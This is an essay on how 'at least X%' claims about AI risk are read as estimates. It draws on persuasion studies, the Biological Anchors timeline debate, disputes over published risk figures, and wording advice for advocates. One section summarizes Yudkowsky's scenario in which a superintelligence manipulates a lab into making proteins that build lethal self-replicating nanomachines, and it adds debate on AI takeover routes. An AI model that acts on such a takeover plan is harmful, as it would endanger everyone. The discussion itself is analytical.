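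Someone who put the risk at 25% because he assumed experts were seriously worried may conclude from "at least 5%" that they are less worried than he thought, and lower his own estimate. The modest case helps with the doubters it is meant for, but the advocate may lose some people who already agreed with her, since a speech to one audience often reaches the other as well.

Belief can fall below the bound if the listener doesn't accept the argument for it. He may then treat the argument as weak evidence, like the tax credit. He is especially likely to forget other causes, because concessions usually leave the advocate defending only one route to catastrophe. Suppose a listener vaguely worries about several ways AI could go wrong. An advocate grants that AI will never be smarter than people and argues that it could still win by force of numbers. If the listener thinks only about that scenario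 and finds it far-fetched, he may end up less worried than before, although she has given him no reason to dismiss the others.

According to Brown University, Sloman suggested that one way to undermine the other side might be to emphasize its weakest argument. Someone who wants to play down AI risk could exploit the effect by repeating the case in which an advocate concedes the most and presenting it as her best. Fernbach and Sloman also said that the effect is far from inevitable, since jurors, scientists and investors often weigh several pieces of evidence together. An official who has read ten reports on AI risk is probably less susceptible than a voter who has heard one speech.

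### Audiences that suspect exaggeration

Modest claims have an advantage when listeners suspect the speaker of exaggerating. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 5%, an 8% chance that it is 20%, and a 2% chance that it is 50%, for an average of 7.1%. He also thinks the speaker is equally likely to be an honest expert, who knows the risk and states the highest true lower bound, or an alarmist, who says "at least 50%" whatever the facts.

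If she says "at least 50%", he becomes 98% sure that she is an alarmist, and his average estimate rises only to 7.9%. If she says "at least 20%", he knows she is honest, because an alarmist would have gone higher, and his estimate rises to 20%. If she says "at least 5%", he also knows she is honest, but his estimate falls to 5%. In this example, the middle claim persuades him most.

The advantage disappears if alarmists learn to say "at least 20%". Barnett and colleagues note that speakers like this may avoid their strongest arguments to seem neutral, and suspect that some of the people who expected weaker sticks were thinking this way. People who believe that AI companies exaggerate how powerful their products are, or that campaigners exaggerate the danger, may similarly take a low figure as a sign of honesty. Nobody has measured how many people judge AI warnings this way.

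A speaker's reputation should also matter. Many people expect a campaigner to use her best material, like the 67% in the Stick Contest, but they may expect a scientist to hedge. Climate scientists tend to understate, as Brysse and her colleagues argued, so a listener who knows this has less reason to treat a scientist's lower bound as her best estimate.

### Conceding an objection

An advocate who makes a bounding argument also has to say things that favor her opponents. Persuasion researchers have compared *one-sided* messages, which give only the arguments for a position, with *two-sided* messages, which also mention arguments against it. A two-sided message can refute the opposing arguments or leave them unanswered.

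*Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) used 17 different messages and found that two-sided messages that raised an objection and refuted it persuaded people most, followed by one-sided messages, then two-sided messages that raised an objection and left it unanswered. A 1987 *meta-analysis*, which statistically combined the results of earlier studies, had found the same order.

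When researchers combine both versions, the advantage disappears. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed meta-analyses of 30 choices that persuaders face, covering 1,149 studies. For two-sided messages, they used O'Keefe's 1999 collection of 107 comparisons with 20,111 participants. They report each difference as a correlation, r. An r of 0.1 is roughly equivalent to one message persuading 55 people out of 100 and the other persuading 45.

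| Comparison | Average r | Range expected in 95% of new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided rather than one-sided | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 |
| Audience shown as more rather than less vulnerable to a threat | 0.159 | −0.245 to 0.516 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| Remedy shown as more rather than less effective | 0.198 | −0.148 to 0.501 |
| More rather than less evidence | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

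The average persuasive advantage of two-sided messages over one-sided ones is almost exactly zero, but a new study could plausibly favor either kind by a noticeable amount. O'Keefe and Hoeken report a small negative average for two-sided messages that leave the objection unanswered, and no average in that part of their analysis was below −0.049. These results give little reason to expect a large gain or loss from conceding points.

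The other rows suggest that an advocate who says 5% when she believes 30% loses a little persuasiveness, because messages persuade slightly better on average when they make a threat seem more likely to affect the audience. They also suggest that she should explain what would reduce the risk. People who hear that a precaution works are somewhat more persuaded, and a bounding argument about the size of the risk can easily leave this out. But none of these studies compared a bound with an estimate, and for every row except the last, some new studies would probably find the opposite.

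It isn't obvious which kind of two-sided message a bounding argument is. Someone who says "Progress may slow down, but even then the risk is at least 5%" is arguing that a slowdown wouldn't make us safe, without disputing that one will happen. This answers the objection for a listener who follows the whole sentence, but one who remembers only the first half has heard an expert on AI risk agree with the skeptics without answering them.

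An advocate can avoid this by also explaining why she doesn't share the assumption she has granted. MacAskill and Moorhouse do something similar with the software feedback loop. Research on refutation suggests that adding this explanation should persuade people better than the concession alone, although no one seems to have tested it with a bounding argument.

### Adding more reasons

Another way to defend a modest claim is to give more arguments for it. In the Harris experiment, a weak remark did no harm after a strong one. *The paradox of argument strength*, a 2024 paper, found that weak arguments did reduce support for a plan to renovate a public swimming pool, because people seemed to average the arguments instead of adding them up. Sixty-two people who read one strong argument for the plan gave it an average rating of 4.32, while 56 people who read the same argument alongside four weak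 ones gave it 4.04.

In another of the paper's studies, moderately strong arguments did add to the effect of a strong one. The difference in the swimming pool study was modest, but it suggests that an advocate shouldn't add every remotely plausible scenario to her case just because each one raises the calculated risk.

People who give good reasons can still reveal something they didn't intend to. In *The lady doth protest too much!* (2026), a University of Edinburgh study, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues looked at people who justify themselves more than they need to. Sixty participants each read 16 text-message exchanges in which one person told another that she had done or decided something, either trivial, such as ordering takeout, or important, such as moving to a new apartment. She gave either no reasons or four good ones.

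Participants then rated how favorably she had expected her friend to see the action, and how favorably the friend would see it now. When she gave four reasons for something trivial, participants inferred that she had expected disapproval, but the reasons neither raised nor lowered the friend's final opinion. For important decisions, participants showed no sign of inferring this, and the reasons improved the friend's final opinion.

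The researchers had predicted that unnecessary reasons might lower the final rating, but their results don't show this. They suggest that the reasons may have raised the rating while the suspicion they caused lowered it, so the two effects canceled out. They compared only zero reasons with four, so one or two might have worked better than either number.

A warning about human extinction is much more like the important decisions than the takeout. Listeners expect reasons for a serious claim, and the Edinburgh results suggest that giving reasons is safe. The study may apply more to the concessions. If an advocate grants six skeptical assumptions to an audience that had thought of only one, they may conclude that the case against her is stronger than they had realized.

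### What nobody has tested on AI risk

None of these experiments used a message about AI risk, and nobody appears to have tested whether a lower bound on that risk worries people more or less than a best estimate. People may well react differently outside the laboratory. In the Stick Contest, everyone knew that the strongest possible evidence was a 9-inch stick and that the contestant could see every stick. Few people who hear "at least 5%" know what the strongest argument about AI would look like, or whether the speaker has one, so they may be slower to notice that a stronger claim is missing.

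A fairly simple experiment could test this directly by randomly assigning people to four groups. One group would read that an expert puts the risk at 30%, another that she says it is at least 5%, and a third that she says it is at least 5% and explains that she has granted the skeptics' assumptions. The fourth would read nothing. Everyone would then say what they think the expert believes, what they believe themselves, and whether they support a particular measure such as mandatory safety testing.

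The third question is necessary because belief in the risk and support for testing can move in opposite directions. Someone might lower his estimate of the risk from 25% to 10% after reading "at least 5%" and still become more willing to support testing, because he has learned that even 5% would justify it. If an experiment measured only his estimate, the argument would appear to have failed.

Such an experiment could also help separate the two explanations of the weak evidence effect. If people lower their estimates because they assume the expert has made her strongest claim, telling them why she argued from the skeptics' assumptions should remove most of the drop. If they lower them because they have stopped thinking about other routes to catastrophe, knowing her reasons should reduce the drop much less, and a reminder of those routes should reduce it more.

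## AI forecasts and warnings whose bounds were read as estimates

Nobody has run that experiment, but writers on AI risk have argued for years about how readers interpreted their numbers. Some readers mistook a bound for an estimate, while others correctly read a number as an estimate and then heard its defenders say it was a bound.

### A forecast that was both a bound and a best guess

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of the research on AI safety, asked its analyst Ajeya Cotra to estimate when *transformative AI* would arrive. This means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra shared her draft report in 2020. People call it Biological Anchors, because it uses biology to guess how much computation such an AI would need. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the method in *Biological Anchors* (2022):

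1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Cotra assumed that an AI system would need ten times as many to match it.
2. Training the system takes far more computation than running it. Cotra made six guesses ("anchors") at how much the training would have taken with the methods of 2020, and gave each a weight.
3. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years.
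4. Computing would get cheaper and companies would spend more on it. The forecast date is when the falling cost of training meets the rising amount that somebody would pay.

| Basis of the guess | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| A neural network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| A neural network that gets feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
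| A neural network that gets feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| The information in the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| All animal brains in the history of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six guesses were much too low. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100.

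These dates can be read as bounds or as estimates. Cotra argued that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. That would make 2052 a soft upper bound on the date, and 50% a soft lower bound on the probability that it arrives by then. The bounds are soft because the route might not work, or something other than computing power might delay it. Cotra thought these considerations roughly offset one another, and recommended reading the results as "a rough central estimate". Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, quotes the relevant passages in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021).

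In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that the model's results had been close to her overall view in 2020. She gave those results as about a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of around 2050, so a reader who took 2052 as her best estimate was right to within a couple of years.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (August 2021), Karnofsky called Cotra's biological anchors framework the best available method for making a "best guess estimate" of when transformative AI will arrive. That November, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he told skeptics that the framework was not meant to identify the most likely year. He explained that climate models try to include every major factor that affects the temperature, whereas Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. A commenter on Cotra's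 *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), however, praised her framework as the equivalent of an actual climate model.

Karnofsky's bounds were also of an unusual kind. For each date he gave the range of probabilities that he could sympathize with:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
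| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

These are limits on what he thought a sensible person could believe, and they could all be wrong if sensible people were missing the same thing. His 50% for 2060 wasn't quite a best estimate either. He wrote that he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. On most subjects he would translate that as 60–65%, but here he lowered the figure because he thought people making such a strange claim bear a burden of proof.

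In December 2021, Yudkowsky (2021) attacked the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters. One of these, the roboticist Hans Moravec, estimated the brain's computing power in 1988 and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. The hardware arrived close to when he expected, but human-level AI did not. Yudkowsky argues that the computation needed depends on how much people know about building minds, which nobody can plot on a graph. He also points out that forecasters tend to place human-level AI thirty years away, as the 2020 report does with its median of 2050.

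Most of the dialogue treats 2050 as a prediction. Near the end, the imaginary Open Philanthropy asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound on the computation required. Yudkowsky answers that it does so only if the assumed design can work at all, and he suspects it can't. His opponent replies that he then can't also call the forecast predictably too late. Yudkowsky grants "some justice to that" and says that the method gives very little information about dates, but that he has separate reasons for expecting AI sooner.

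Karnofsky replied that most of Yudkowsky's attack was aimed at assumptions the report doesn't make, and he was right that Cotra had allowed for other routes to transformative AI. But reading the report as a bound answers only the objection that AI will arrive by a route that needs less compute. It doesn't answer the objection that the route whose compute she estimated might not work at all, so Yudkowsky's answer about the upper bound was the most relevant part of his essay. Yudkowsky was also right to read 2050 as an estimate, because Cotra had published it as a median and Karnofsky had recommended her method for making best guesses.

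### How the bound and the estimate aged

The upper bound has held up better than the estimate. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, finds that AI has improved largely as Cotra assumed, through more computing power and more efficient algorithms, without the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. That makes it harder to argue that her route won't work. But most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so a median in the 2050s looks much too late. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast.

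The largest error was in the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra had expected about 30% a year, and it turned out to be about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that the effective computing power available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Ten years of growth at the actual rate cover as much ground as

10 × ln(10.7) / ln(3.6) ≈ 18.5 years

at the expected one. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of about 2030.

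Cotra had deliberately chosen a slower rate for this input than her main source showed. That source was a study of image-recognition programs in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought progress toward transformative AI would be slower than progress on a narrow test. Without that adjustment, her estimate would still have been far below 200%, so most of the error came from the study she relied on. It measured progress on an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. She had also written that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

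Karnofsky's lower bound of 10% by 2036 looks safe, but his own estimate has since risen above his upper limit. In December 2025 he wrote that he gave more than a 50% chance of AI this powerful by about 2031. Four years earlier he had found it hard to sympathize with anyone who put the chance above 50% by 2036.

He was answering Yudkowsky (2025), who argues in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that public concessions like "10% by 2036" were one of the main ways Open Philanthropy and its allies did damage. Yudkowsky imagines a steamship that has hit an iceberg. Someone is yelling at the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few have begun to listen. Then a man in a much more expensive suit announces that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

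The same figure would alarm people who had assumed there was no danger. Karnofsky says in his reply that a 10–50% chance by 2036 seemed reason enough to act urgently, and was a bold bet compared with what most people believed. He compares himself to a trader who has to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, and so doesn't need a full forecast of its price. Another commenter pointed out that the foundation was also one of the few groups preparing for AI to arrive early, and had made many of its grants with that in mind.

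Both sides have a point, but about different uses of the number. A funder could act on the lower bound. But Open Philanthropy's reputation also gave its published figures weight with people who had no grants to make and little to go on except the number. No one knows how many of them the 10% alarmed and how many it reassured, so Yudkowsky's claim of net damage is unproven.

People also attributed the 2050 median to researchers who did not hold it. Yudkowsky's complaint covered Oxford researchers close to the foundation. One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum came from a person who had run an exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, in which eight participants each drew a curve of when they expected human-level AI. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, but four of the eight fell between 2032 and 2034, and the middle of the group was 2034.

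Audiences will also readily supply an estimate when a speaker declines to give one, as happened to Yudkowsky. He maintains that the right answer to Cotra was "I don't know", but another participant inferred that his median was 2028 to 2030. The participant based this on a 2017 bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030 and a 2022 tweet that children conceived that year had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The bet was partly a joke, and it was an unusual bet because nobody could collect if the world ended.

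### "At least 10%" and "between 1% and 10%"

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, had made a milder complaint in 2021. He thought people in effective altruism, the movement to which Open Philanthropy belongs, had a habit of publishing low figures about AI, and he gave two examples.

In 2016, Karnofsky said "with moderate robustness" that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was at least 10%, and with high robustness that it was at least 1%. Bensinger could see why someone would state only the lower bound, since it is easier to defend and was enough to justify the work of Karnofsky's foundation. But he objected that readers never learned the actual estimate and came away anchored to the lowest number Karnofsky considered reasonable.

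Karnofsky stated his bound clearly. He used "at least" twice and told readers how firmly he held each figure, so anyone who reported that he put the chance at 10% misread him. But the attendance experiments suggest that a typical reader would make this mistake, and Karnofsky gave readers no central estimate to use instead. In 2021 he offered central figures for 2060 and 2100, but his figure for 2036 was still "at least 10%".

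Bensinger's second example is an estimate rather than a bound. In 2017 the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours estimated that the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century was between 1% and 10%. A reader who concluded that 80,000 Hours thought the risk was a few percent understood the claim correctly. Bensinger objected that the range was too low. He believed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would have put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%, the top of the published range. He added that great uncertainty is a reason to widen a range, not to squeeze it toward the bottom.

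Another commenter doubted the 80% and offered to bet against it. Even if Bensinger was right about the researchers, 80,000 Hours could have had reasons to disagree with them, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety. One participant described two camps, one at about 3% and the other at about 30%, and suspected both of bias, the first because it gives low numbers to protect its reputation and the second because its members chose the field out of worry.

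Joseph Carlsmith's report on AI takeover put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Bensinger thought this was far too low, partly because he, like Yudkowsky, was suspicious of multiplying the probabilities of premises. He also worried that authors treat a low number as the cautious choice because it sounds less alarmist.

Carlsmith replied that his 5% was a tentative best guess, not a lower bound or a softened claim, and that his range ran from 0.1% to 40%. He agreed that someone deciding what to prepare for should pay attention to the higher figures. But he wanted to keep that decision separate from judging what is most likely true, and he thought that inflating a number for the sake of caution also has drawbacks.

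In 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10%, which fits what he had said, since people revise a best guess when their views change. Readers who quoted 5% as his 2021 estimate were right.

Some public silence about AI in those years does look like softening. A participant in the 2025 discussion recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers took the possibility of AI arriving early seriously but didn't want to say so publicly. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of one event, and the motive differs from the one Bensinger had in mind, which was the fear of sounding alarmist.

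Karnofsky continued to give bounds, writing in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. In the LessWrong version of the 2025 discussion, one reader called the lower limit helpful and the upper one "weirdly unhelpful". Most people at the time would have been surprised to hear that the odds were above 10%, but hardly anyone needed to be told they were below 90%.

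### "Even a 1% chance is enough"

An advocate who says that even a 1% risk of extinction would justify action is describing her threshold for action. Some listeners think she is admitting that the risk is tiny and that her case depends on multiplying it by something enormous. Philosophers call the extreme version of that kind of argument *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands your wallet and promises a huge reward in return. However little you believe him, he can name a reward big enough to make the deal look worthwhile.

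A 1% chance that everyone dies is serious even without counting future generations. With more than 8 billion people alive, it means more than 80 million deaths on average, and engineers who design bridges and reactors worry about much smaller chances. This argument differs from one that justifies concern about a tiny risk by counting enormous numbers of future lives. One way to tell which argument an advocate is making is to ask what she would do if the risk turned out to be one in a trillion. If she would drop the subject, her concern depends on the risk exceeding some threshold. If she would just cite more future lives, she is making the second argument.

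Readers can misunderstand such an argument even when the writer explicitly rules out that reading. One writer who thinks AI disaster very likely published a forum post urging people to be as conservative about AI as engineers are about bridges. The writer stated in the post that it was not an argument for making extinction a priority "even if it's very unlikely". A commenter still objected that worrying about AI-designed nanotechnology was like worrying that a bridge would speed up its traffic a million times. The writer replied that the post was meant for people whose own probabilities were closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 1,000, and who were unconcerned anyway.

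The commenter then fairly pointed out that a 10% figure isn't "conservative" for someone whose best estimate of the chance of disaster is already 10%, because it includes no safety margin. By using terms from bridge-building, the writer had implied that the probability was small and the caution was large, but the argument was meant to work with no extra caution.

Small probabilities can also enter the argument honestly, at a later step. Another commenter supposed that the risk is 10%, that a serious response would give humanity a 20% chance of surviving a catastrophe it otherwise would not, and that speaking out raises the chance of such a response from 2% to 2.5%. Speaking out then improves humanity's chance of survival by

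10% × 20% × 0.5% = 0.01%.

The one-in-10,000 figure measures how much difference the speaker's own action makes, though a listener may mistake it for her estimate of the danger. A single vote likewise seldom decides an election, even one that matters a great deal. The improvement would still save 800,000 lives on average, so by the commenter's numbers, speaking out is worthwhile.

Advocates are partly to blame for this confusion, because the phrase doesn't indicate their own estimate. Listeners who know Thorstad's complaint about "nontrivial" probabilities have reason to be wary when the only figure they hear is a small one. Advocates could correct the error with the short reply "I don't think the chance is small," although this would also give skeptics a larger claim to dispute.

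### The nanotechnology scenario

A lower bound can also apply to abilities. In a 2022 essay on why he expects AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky offered what he called a lower-bound model of how a superintelligence might do it. The AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and persuades somebody to mix the results. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds self-copying, bacteria-sized machines out of diamond-like material. These spread through the air, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everybody at once.

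He argued that a superintelligence could do at least this much and that this would be enough, not that it was the most likely course of events. If the superintelligence found a better method, humanity would be no safer.

Many readers treated the scenario as a forecast, which is understandable given how detailed it is. But someone who attacks it on technical grounds may be reading it correctly as a lower bound, because the claim that an AI could do at least this is true only if it could do this. In 2023 a physicist who writes as titotal reviewed research on building with diamond atom by atom and found it very far from anything like Yudkowsky's machines. If those machines are impossible, or would take decades of laboratory work, the scenario is not a lower bound.

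The argument that followed was largely about whether an AI could design such machines without experiments. A standard method of simulating molecules accurately needs computation that grows with the seventh power of their size, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 128. Skeptics concluded that an AI would have to build and test things slowly, where people might notice. Defenders replied that a superintelligence might find shortcuts. One of them imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists thinking for a billion years, with perfect memories but no new experiments and only 10³⁰ operations of computing. This defender guessed that the scientists would have a 40% chance of success, which is far from a demonstrated lower bound.

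Defenders often say that it matters very little whether nanotechnology is easy, because an AI would have other ways to win. That is correct for the broad claim that AI could defeat humanity. Karnofsky's argument from hundreds of millions of human-level copies does not involve nanotechnology, and the defender with the 10,000 scientists thought that weaker AIs would have made humans obsolete before such a superintelligence existed. But one skeptic noted that easy nanotechnology matters a great deal for the narrower claim that everyone could die without warning. An AI that needs power stations, chip factories and people to run them has to keep civilization going for a while, which gives humans time to react.

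Some defenders do treat the scenario as a forecast. The post about bridges predicted that AI would achieve this kind of nanotechnology within a few months to a few years of matching human scientists. Readers who have seen such statements could understandably miss that Yudkowsky labeled his version a lower bound.

The title of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 story about how AI might develop, drew a similar reaction. One of its authors said in the 2025 discussion that the story described a plausible course of events in roughly the most likely single year, which can be much earlier than the median, and was never a confident prediction for 2027. Yudkowsky thought the title would damage its authors' credibility once 2027 came. They had considered calling it "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and the lead author said that in hindsight this would have been better. Another participant defended the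 published title, arguing that the alternatives would have attracted less attention.

### Precautionary safety levels

AI companies sometimes make statements that err in the opposite direction. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

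Like the nuclear engineer, Anthropic had to show that a danger was below a threshold, but it couldn't. That failure doesn't show that the danger was above the threshold. Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure that a model is below the threshold, and its tests leave it 85% sure. It must use the strict safeguards, even though it thinks the model is probably below it.

Press reports differed in how much of this they kept. Axios reported that Anthropic had placed the model at level 3 of a four-point scale, meaning that it posed significantly higher risk. *Time* quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was dangerous, only that it couldn't rule it out. Axios described a real classification but left out the doubt behind it, so its readers could easily conclude that the tests had shown the model to be dangerous. The specialists'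 doubts about the ventilated store were lost in the same way.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Such designations could also produce the opposite error. Someone who has seen several precautionary labels and no disaster may assume that the next label is precautionary too, even if it rests on a positive finding.

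Anthropic's statement of November 2026 described what the company expected to happen, not a worst case. In an amended securities filing, the company said that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or merely expects it, and Anthropic said that it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A headline announcing that Claude had crossed the threshold would therefore misstate the evidence, because Anthropic did not base the decision on what it had observed in current models. The statement still went further than Anthropic's statement of May 2025, which said only that the company couldn't exclude a danger.

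## How to state a lower bound so that it is read as one

An advocate who argues that the risk from AI is "at least 5%" can give her best estimate as well, label her concessions, and explain why she chose such a low figure, so that readers don't take 5% as her own estimate. She can also ask some readers what they think she believes. Researchers have tested parts of this advice on climate forecasts and advertisements, but apparently not on warnings about AI.

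### Giving the best estimate beside the bound

An author could state both numbers: "I think the risk is about 30%, and I can show that it is at least 5%." Nuclear engineers do something similar when they report a best estimate plus uncertainty. Stating both would also address Rob Bensinger's complaint that readers who see only a low bound never learn the author's actual estimate.

Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, tested how people react to an estimate with and without limits. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), they randomly assigned 1,174 American adults to read different forecasts of sea level rise over the next century. Some read only the most likely rise, about 4 feet. Others read the same estimate with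 a worst case, or with both a worst case of 7 feet and a best case of 1 foot.

In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe reports that people who read an estimate of sea level rise along with its best and worst cases were more likely to report high trust in scientists than people who read only the estimate, by 7.9 percentage points. Adding only the worst case did not produce this gain. People who read the full range also thought sea level rise was a more serious problem.

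Everyone saw the best estimate, so the experiment can't show what happens when a speaker leaves it out. But the experiment does give the advocate a reason to add a high figure as well as a low one: "My estimate is 30%. I can defend at least 5%, and I can't rule out 60%."

Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. This eliminated the gain in trust, and the share reporting high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the estimate. An advocate who ends with "and nobody knows what else could go wrong" may lose trust in the same way. If that uncertainty matters to the decision, she should mention it anyway.

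Howe and her colleagues measured trust and concern, but a reader can trust a forecaster and still misunderstand her. The test of a window advertisement that promised savings of "up to 47%" comes closer to measuring understanding. Adding the true average helped, but only about a quarter of people then gave that figure, perhaps because 47% was still the advertiser's main claim. So the advocate should probably put her 30% first.

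Another reason to include a high figure is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 people, who tended to avoid adjustments that felt extreme. In one study, people were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum adjustment was 6 than when it was 15. By the same logic, 30% may seem more extreme to a listener who hears "5% to 30%" than to one who hears "5% to 60%", where it falls near the middle.

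A very low bound may also do more harm than a moderate one. In *Anchoring Revisited*, participants judged whether a quantity was above or below a given number and then estimated it. The gap between estimates made after low numbers and those made after high numbers was larger when the numbers were more extreme. If this carries over to AI risk, an advocate who concedes more than her audience asks for will weaken her argument and further lower people's guesses about her own opinion.

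### Labeling the concessions

British nuclear regulators have a rule for safety cases, the documents in which an operator argues that a site is safe, that would suit AI advocates too. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets it out as principle SC.5 in its guidance to inspectors, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). A safety case should identify its optimistic assumptions and uncertainties, and how much they matter, as well as any conservatism it claims. ONR warns that an unduly pessimistic case "can mislead" people who use it to make decisions. It also wants authors to state potential weaknesses clearly, for example in the summary, where a busy manager will see them.

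ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, has a separate principle on uncertainty and conservatism. It adds that analysts who apply several conservatisms may need to check whether the combined conservatism is still appropriate.

The advocate can write a similar list. Suppose her 30% is again an 80% chance that very powerful AI arrives times a 37.5% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. She reaches 5% as follows:

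| Assumption | Does she believe it? | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows, so the chance that very powerful AI arrives falls from 80% to 40% | No | Halves it, from 30% to 15% |
| Developers use the extra time well, so the chance that it causes a catastrophe falls from 37.5% to 12.5% | No | Cuts it to a third, from 15% to 5% |
| Even careful developers would fail at least one time in eight | Yes | If this is wrong, the bound is too high |

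The last row is the counterpart of "optimism" in SC.5. A nuclear operator has to disclose assumptions that could make a plant look too safe, and an advocate should likewise disclose those that could make AI look too dangerous. A skeptic can then go straight to the one-in-eight figure, the premise he has most reason to dispute.

Saying that a concession halves the risk is better than saying that it removes 15 percentage points, because the number of points depends on the order of the concessions. If the concession about careful developers came first, the risk would fall from 30% to 10%, and the concession about slow progress would then remove only 5 points.

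The evidence for labeling assumptions comes from professional experience. In the case of the ventilated store, for example, an unlabeled assumption led to plans for unnecessary equipment. Nobody appears to have tested whether a list like this changes what ordinary readers infer. ONR's inspectors are trained to read safety cases, but a newspaper reader may never see the table.

Safety Case Forum also suggests removing some of the unquantified conservatism so the analyst can show a larger margin in numbers. An advocate could do this by leaving her estimate alone and comparing it with her action threshold. If she thinks the risk is 30% and testing is worthwhile above 1%, she can say testing would make sense even if she has overestimated the risk thirtyfold. This doesn't rule out a larger overestimate, so a skeptic who thinks she has made one will still need an argument.

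### Explaining why the figure is so low

A listener infers that the advocate can't defend a figure above 5% partly because he sees no other reason for her to stop there. She can give him another reason by saying, "I have assumed slow progress and careful developers because many of you expect them."

Two experiments make it plausible that explaining the choice of a lower bound would help people read it as one. In the Stick Contest, weak evidence backfired only among people who expected a contestant to lead with the strongest evidence. And people guessed higher after "more than 60" CDs when the storage unit was the reason for choosing that number. But neither experiment tested an explanation from the speaker, and the median guess about the CDs was still only a third above the bound.

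Listeners sometimes correct for understatement without an explanation. Teigen describes research on doctors who soften bad news by saying that a tumor is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognize the understatement, though those who take it literally can be misled. Most people expect doctors to break bad news gently, but they have no such expectation of AI researchers, so an advocate can't rely on them to adjust her figure upward.

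An explanation is also easy to fake. Someone whose best estimate is 5% could claim to have chosen that figure out of generosity to skeptics, so a suspicious listener may ignore the claim. If the speaker adds "my own estimate is about 30%", people can hold her to it later, which gives them more reason to believe her.

### Three rewritten versions

The original sentence was "The risk of an AI catastrophe is at least 5%." The advocate could replace it with any of these:

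1. "Suppose progress slows and developers are careful. I expect neither, but even then the risk is at least 5%, which is enough to justify safety testing."
2. "I think the risk is about 30%. Even if progress slows and developers are careful, it is at least 5%, and safety testing is worth its cost above 1%."
3. "I think the risk is about 30%. Safety testing would be worth its cost at 1%, so it makes sense even if I'm overestimating the risk thirtyfold."

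A reader of version 1 should infer that the writer's estimate is above 5%, but can't tell how far above, and should notice that she hasn't said whether she would support a halt to development. Version 2 gives her estimate, her bound and her threshold, so the reader can accept the case for testing while rejecting the 30% figure. Version 3 gives her estimate and shows that the case for testing holds even if that estimate is far off, but the reader shouldn't conclude that she has ruled out a risk below 1%.

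Version 2 is probably the best for most purposes. If a journalist prints only its first sentence, readers still get the advocate's estimate. The part of version 1 most likely to appear in a headline is "at least 5%". This is a judgment about how journalists quote people, and the advocate can check how readers respond before she publishes.

### Testing the wording on readers

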